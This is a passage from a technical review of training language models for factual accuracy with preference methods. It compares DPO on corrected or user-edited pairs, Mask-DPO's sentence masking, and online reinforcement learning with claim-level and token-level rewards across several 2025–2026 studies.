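| DPO with the token-level term | +1.4 | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| APO-down with the anchor | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +7.4 |
| StalePO | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 |
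| StalePO, judged by translators | +15.9 | +37.3 | −3.5 | +13.8 |

Professional translators checked 2,000 segments and found almost the same overall gain as Claude did. Amazon doesn't publish the absolute pass rates, so it is unclear how many segments still fail.

StalePO lost 5.4 points on factual accuracy according to Claude and 3.5 according to the translators, while plain fine-tuning gained 1.5. The losses the translators found were mostly minor cases of untranslated text, with little change in mistranslations or omissions. The style guide asks for everyday English loanwords written in Hindi script, and the model seems to have applied this rule too broadly.

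Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that all three parts of the loss are necessary. In their results, no single part achieves much on its own, but APO-down with the anchor already produced half of the total gain. They trained each version only once, so their error ranges cover variation from repeated sampling of the trained model but not from repeated training.

Word overlap with the post-edits would have given the opposite ranking. Fine-tuning raised BLEU, a standard overlap score, from 37.4 to 45.8, while StalePO lowered it to 36.4. Overlap measures had the same bias in the SALT experiments.

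In Turkish, with 10,000 unfiltered post-edits, StalePO raised the share of segments passing every check by 4.6 points, while DPO lowered it by 0.2 points. Accuracy rose by a point instead of falling. No translators checked these results, and Dhaipule and colleagues tested no other losses in Turkish.

### Would fresh corrections have worked with DPO?

The rejected responses in these experiments always came from the old system. Dhaipule and colleagues did not train a model on corrections of GPT-OSS's own translations, so they can't show that staleness made DPO fail. The heavy edits or the narrow focus on style could also have caused the failure. A direct test would have translators edit GPT-OSS's translations of the same Hindi segments, then run DPO on equal numbers of old and new post-edits.

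DPO can work with corrections of other models' mistakes, as it did when LLaVA 1.5 was trained on RLHF-V's data. It can even work with pairs in which both responses are worse than the model's own. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses from weaker models. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses cut its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, but DPO on the pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5.

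A simpler experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how this works and how it can go wrong. They took a model that normally wrote about six bold headings per answer and trained it with DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two. Afterwards it wrote 81 per answer, making nearly every word a heading. The model had learned to prefer more headings, but not how many to use. StalePO's excess of loanwords may be a milder case of the same problem.

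Preference data can also become outdated in other ways. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), reward models for a chat product picked the preferred response in only about 50% to 60% of comparisons from later batches, compared with 50% for guessing.

Language models could supply fresh corrections more cheaply than translators, and *North Small Translate* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a stronger model edits an internal system's drafts. But language models edit too much. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), a human post-editor changed 52.2% of the segments in human drafts, while language models changed 87% to 99%. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) found that a model was no more likely to change words the drafting model had been unsure about than other words. A model can be confidently wrong, so this doesn't prove that the edits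 missed the errors. Fresh machine edits would probably bring the rejected response closer to the current model's output but locate its errors less precisely.

### Learning from user edits

People who use a model to draft emails or reports also correct its output, without being paid as annotators. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that each edit can train a model in three ways. The edited text is an example to imitate through fine-tuning. The edited and original texts form a preference pair for DPO. The amount of editing is a penalty that reinforcement learning can try to reduce.

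Their theory assumes that users edit towards an ideal policy $\pi_\star$ in a balanced way:

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi_\star(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}$$

Here $q(y'\mid x,y)$ is the probability that a user changes response $y$ into $y'$. If the ideal policy makes the biography with 1907 a hundred times as probable as the one with 1912, users must be a hundred times as likely to change 1912 to 1907 as to change 1907 to 1912. The theory also assumes that a user turns any response into the best one with probability at least $\gamma$.

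Under these assumptions, one round of edits leaves at most a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the original distance from the ideal policy. That is at most a fifth when $\gamma=0.8$, but up to nine tenths when $\gamma=0.1$. Fine-tuning copies the edited texts, so its guarantee includes this leftover error however much data there is. DPO's guarantee doesn't, but DPO needs more data when the edits cover the relevant responses poorly. Reinforcement learning is the most efficient when the cost is easy to learn and the original model already gives good responses reasonable probability.

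The argument for DPO also requires the original text to come from the reference model. If an older model $\pi_{\text{old}}$ wrote it, working through the same steps gives the log-odds that $y'$ is the edited version of $y$, rather than the reverse, as

$$\frac{c(y)-c(y')}{\beta}+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}$$

where $c$ is the expected editing cost. Only the first term reflects quality. The other two vanish when the two models are the same, and nearly cancel when the edit is light and both models treat the changed words similarly. Heavy edits of an old system's drafts, like Amazon's, can leave a large distortion that DPO would mistake for a difference in quality.

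Misra and colleagues tested fine-tuning and DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but not reinforcement learning. Another language model played the user and edited summaries and emails to suit hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer format. A "strong" user applied every preference when editing the training data, and a "weak" user applied only some. The strong user did all the editing in the test. The table gives the amount of editing per word of the model's response, so lower is better.

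| Training | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, the results of fine-tuning depended heavily on how thoroughly users had edited. The method in the last row tries the three trained models on new tasks and increasingly favours the one whose outputs need the least editing. It was never the best, but it avoided the worst results about as well as the combined loss did.

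The model in training wrote the rejected responses here, unlike in the translation experiments. DPO still made summaries worse than no training when it learned from the strong user's edits, so on-policy rejected responses are evidently not enough to make DPO work. Adding a likelihood term to DPO gave the best result in the column. Part of the trouble with DPO alone was that the trained models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, even though Misra and colleagues trimmed long repetitions before scoring. The edits concerned style, so the experiment doesn't measure accuracy.

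Real users' edits pose a further problem for accuracy, because users know things that the model doesn't. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 AI-drafted notes that clinicians had edited. They estimate that more than 45% contain at least one edit that the model's input doesn't support. For instance, a clinician might add a recent lab result, and a model trained on that note could learn to invent lab results.

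Since the real notes are private, Jeong and colleagues simulated edits to hospital summaries, using details from summaries that clinicians had written. They fine-tuned three small models on the edited summaries. Training on all the edits brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians' versions but made them less faithful to the patient's records. Qwen-2.5-7B's score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point accuracy scale. When GPT-5.5 identified the unsupported edits and Jeong and colleagues reversed them before training, the models kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of faithfulness.

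The filter is imperfect and agreed with clinicians on 78% of the edits checked for one of the models. Jeong and colleagues report results only for fine-tuning. The same problem would be worse with DPO, because an unsupported lab result would appear in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, and DPO trains most strongly on the differences between the two.

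## Locating errors without editing: Mask-DPO and online training

Correcting a response requires a fact-checker to find the false statement and an editor to write a true one. The editing introduced the borrowed wording, unfamiliar facts and unsupported additions that caused problems in earlier experiments. If the fact-checker's labels could guide training directly, developers could skip the editing.

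### How Mask-DPO works

Mask-DPO starts from ordinary sampled-and-verified pairs. Gu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each training question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a labelling model, ANAH-v2, marked every sentence as true or false. They used the answer with the highest share of true sentences as the chosen response and the one with the lowest share as the rejected response.

The loss then skips the false sentences in the chosen response and the true sentences in the rejected one:

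$$\ell_{\text{mask}}=-\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\Bigl[\sum_{s\in T_w}\log\rho(s)-\sum_{s\in F_l}\log\rho(s)\Bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here $T_w$ is the set of true sentences in the chosen response and $F_l$ is the set of false sentences in the rejected one. The ratio $\rho$ from the DPO loss is now computed for each sentence separately, given the prompt and the earlier sentences in the same response.

Suppose the model writes two four-sentence biographies of Marta Lindqvist:

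| Chosen response | Mask-DPO | Rejected response | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Marta Lindqvist was born in Uppsala." (true) | raises | "Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist." (true) | skips |
| "She spent nine summers on Gotland." (true) | raises | "She published her flora of Gotland in 1912." (false) | lowers |
| "Her flora of the island came out in 1907." (true) | raises | "She moved to Visby in 1915." (false) | lowers |
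| "She later taught at a school in Visby." (false) | skips | "She later taught in Kalmar." (true) | skips |

Ordinary DPO raises the probability of all four sentences on the left and lowers the probability of all four on the right, so three of its eight changes go in the wrong direction. It even teaches the model to prefer Visby to Kalmar as the place where Lindqvist taught. If each change doubled or halved a sentence's probability, the DPO margin would be $8\log 2$, about 5.55, and three eighths of it would come from changes in the wrong direction. Mask-DPO would make only the five correct changes, for a margin of $5\log 2$, about 3.47.

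Sentences are still a coarse unit for masking. If the model had written "Her flora came out in 1907, and she later taught in Visby", the mask would discard the correct date along with the wrong town. Min and colleagues found that sentences mixing true and false claims were common in biographies written by ChatGPT.

### Results and ablations

The training set has 8,046 questions on 2,682 topics. Gu and colleagues tested the model on 177 questions from the same dataset, about topics that were not in the training set, and on 183 biographies. Higher numbers in the table are better.

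| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | True sentences (ANAH-v2) | FActScore, same questions | FActScore, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.2% | 19.4 | 30.3 |
| FactTune | 56.8% | 22.7 | 38.0 |
| Ordinary DPO, pairs ranked by ANAH-v2 | 68.4% | 23.4 | – |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6 | 39.4 |

Comparing Mask-DPO with ordinary DPO on pairs from the same labeller isolates the effect of the mask. The mask adds 9.1 points when ANAH-v2 is used for scoring, but ANAH-v2 also labelled the training data. It adds 2.1 points when FActScore is used.

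ANAH-v2 also counts a sentence with no factual claim as true. One Mask-DPO answer about the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant, ends with the hope that the reader now understands what a hei-tiki is, and such a sentence would raise the score. The model trained with Mask-DPO wrote more sentences that ANAH-v2 accepted than the untrained model did (548 against 461), but FActScore counted almost the same number of correct facts per answer (5.90 against 5.95). Some of the larger gain on ANAH-v2 may therefore come from filler.

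On biographies, Mask-DPO beat FactTune by only 1.4 points, and there is no result for ordinary DPO with ANAH-v2's labels. Compared with the untrained model, Mask-DPO cut false claims per biography from 31.6 to 15.2 but also cut correct claims from 16.8 to 12.2.

The source of the samples mattered more than the mask. When a different model, InternLM2-7B, wrote both responses, the ANAH-v2 score was 59.4% instead of 77.5%. When Llama wrote the chosen responses with a reference document in the prompt, the score fell to 39.4%, about ten points below the untrained model. The mask should have removed most of the false sentences from those chosen responses, yet the trained model wrote nearly three times as many false sentences as before training. Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between the two prompts. The trained model also wrote more than twice as many sentences overall, so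 the effect of unfamiliar facts is hard to separate from the effect of length, as in FLAME's experiment with retrieved biographies.

DPO-Positive, which uses an anchor instead of a mask, did not match Mask-DPO. It scored 67.1%, slightly below ordinary DPO. Covering more topics did help. When trained on a third of the questions, the model scored 69.0% if they covered every topic and 65.0% if they covered only a third of the topics. Anyone paying for corrections might likewise do better to collect a few on each of many subjects.

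### Masks and corrections compared

A mask adds no outside text, so it can't introduce a fact that the model has never produced, even when that fact is the correct answer. If every sampled biography gives 1912 instead of the correct 1907, Mask-DPO can lower the probability of the sentence containing 1912, but nothing in the pair favours 1907. The lost probability may go to another wrong year, such as 1910, or to a sentence with no date. The effect is similar to FENCE's deletion of unfamiliar facts.

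This matters more often when the model rarely produces the true answer. If it writes 1907 in 2% of its biographies, at least one of 32 samples will contain that date about 48% of the time. If it writes 1907 in one in a million, the chance is about 0.003%. Corrections can therefore add the most when the true answer is rare in samples, but that is also when the model is least likely to have learned it. The useful cases are probably facts that the model has learned but seldom states.

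When Gu and colleagues picked the best of 32 answers from the untrained model for each test question, only 76% of the sentences were true. Masking would exclude the remaining sentences, whereas an editor could correct them.

Corrected pairs also locate errors more precisely than Mask-DPO, which lowers the probability of the whole sentence "She published her flora of Gotland in 1912", including the words that are true. In a corrected pair, the words before the date are the same in both versions, so they cancel in the loss. The sentences Mask-DPO contrasts may differ in how specific they are, since a precise date is easier to get wrong than a general remark. Training could then favour vague sentences, which would be consistent with the loss of correct claims in biographies.

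*HII-DPO* (2026), a method for image descriptions, uses sentence-level pairs like SENTINEL's, which need no editor. But the model still has to produce a true sentence where the two responses diverge.

### Online training

Mask-DPO's pairs are fixed before training, so they gradually stop representing what the model writes. Online reinforcement learning avoids this by sampling from the current model throughout. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers a prompt several times at each step and a program scores the answers. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers that of the others.

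*Learning to Reason for Factuality* compares online training with DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both versions begin with the same fine-tuning on the model's own most accurate answers, which include a written chain of reasoning. The offline version then trains on the length-matched pairs described earlier. The online version uses the reward

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu J$$

where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that web search results support. $J$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The main online model uses $\lambda=0$ and $\mu=0.1$, so it gets no separate reward for detail.

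The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Training | Supported claims, % of total | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| Online, accuracy reward only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
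| Online, accuracy and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Online, accuracy and preference (main model) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

The main online model is no more accurate than the DPO model, but it gives more supported detail and has a much higher win rate when GPT-4o judges the answers. Part of that advantage comes from the preference term, because the DPO pairs were ranked by accuracy alone. The online model trained only on accuracy is a fairer comparison. It leads the DPO model by 1.9 points in accuracy, 4.3 supported claims per answer and 5.7 points in win rate, so fresh samples seem to help.

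Rewarding detail without the preference term gave the best accuracy and the worst win rate. The model had learned to add true statements that were only loosely related to the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes gave one sentence about him and then a list of correct facts about immigration law. Training on corrected pairs gives a model less opportunity to learn this, because the chosen response keeps the subject and most of the content of the original.

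### Does the online advantage hold elsewhere?

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, found a larger gap on Qwen3-8B. In long answers, the share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 53.4% with DPO and to 40.6% with online training that rewarded a similar graded accuracy score. A stricter reward, which gives 1 to an answer with no detected contradiction and 0 to any other, lowered the share to 37.5%. It kept the AlpacaEval score almost unchanged (54.7 before and 53.9 after), whereas the graded reward cut it to 42.2. With the strict reward, biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6 but kept nearly all their correct ones (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so the model had mostly dropped its errors without replacing them.

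Online training can also give a model a stronger tendency to say less. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used FActScore as the training signal for both DPO and GRPO on a 14-billion-parameter model. The biography score rose from 48.7% to 53.0% with DPO and to 57.6% with GRPO. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed answers, a judge preferred the DPO model's answers to the original model's in 47.2% of cases, but the GRPO model's in only 29.6%.

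*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) independently retested five published methods, two offline and three online, by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each and comparing the results on the same tests. Almost none of the differences from the starting model were significant improvements, and the online methods did no better than the offline ones. The online method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* raised accuracy on biographies by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original paper. But Amatya and colleagues ran about a tenth of the original training steps and updated only a small set of added weights, so they treat this result as a test of the smaller training budget, not of the full method.

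Mask-DPO was not among the five. The most similar method was FactAlign, which also trains on sentence labels but doesn't pair the responses. Its released model was more accurate than its base model (73.0% versus 67.5%), but the version Amatya and colleagues trained for the common tests showed no significant gain. They also found that checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered measured accuracy by about 20 points and changed how the methods ranked. A lead of one or two points, such as Mask-DPO's over FactTune, is small by comparison.

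### Penalizing only the false words

Standard GRPO applies the same training signal to every token in an answer, so one wrong figure can make the correct tokens less likely too. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) combine online training with labels for individual tokens. They studied answers based on supplied documents and found that only 2.8% of tokens in an average financial answer were false.

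Each false token gets a push of −1. Tokens in true claims split an equal total positive push, and all other tokens get none. With one false token and ten tokens in true claims, each of the ten gets +0.1. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on financial questions. The last column is the product of the share of answers without errors and the share that keep enough of the untrained model's information.

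| Training | Answers without errors | Answers with enough information | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | – | 34.6 |
| GRPO, whole answer scored by share of correct claims | 91.7% | 51.1% | 46.9 |
| BALTO | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6 |
| BALTO, penalty on every token of a false claim | 82.4% | 46.8% | 38.6 |
| BALTO, no push for true claims | 78.2% | 36.1% | 28.2 |
| BALTO, 20% of false tokens missed | 87.5% | 55.7% | 48.7 |
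| BALTO, 20% of true tokens labelled false | 76.5% | 43.4% | 33.2 |

Extending the penalty from the wrong words to the whole false claim lowered the score by 15 points. This is good evidence that locating errors precisely matters, and it suggests that working with whole sentences makes Mask-DPO less effective. It also supports the reasoning behind corrected pairs.

False alarms did more damage than missed errors, as expected from the argument about RAG-HAT's detector. But the test exaggerates the difference, because true tokens are far more common than false ones, so mislabelling 20% of them creates many more mistakes than mislabelling the same share of false ones.

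### No direct comparison with corrected pairs

As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare either Mask-DPO or online training with DPO on corrected pairs. The closest is *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned models on edited versions of their own answers. A fact-checker first labelled each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5, instructed to add nothing new, then removed or softened whatever in the answer came from unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the editing raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the edited answers contained no new information.

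The scores below combine accuracy with the number of correct claims, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 61.5 |
| Online, graded accuracy reward | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Online, all-or-nothing reward | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Fine-tuning on edited answers | 69.1 | 71.8 |

Training on edited answers beat online training on both models, so editing can still be competitive with sampling new answers. But these edits removed doubtful claims without supplying correct ones, and the training used no rejected responses. The models also learned to write the reliability labels into their reasoning, which may account for some of the gain.

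Gu and colleagues' data could be used to compare training on sampled answers with training on corrected ones. For each question, the answer with the fewest true sentences would remain the rejected response. One model would train with Mask-DPO, with the best of the other samples as the preferred response. Another would train with DPO, with a corrected copy of the rejected answer as the preferred response. Checking whether each corrected fact appeared in any of the 32 samples would show whether corrections help most when no sample contains the fact, or do harm in those cases because the fact is unfamiliar to the model.
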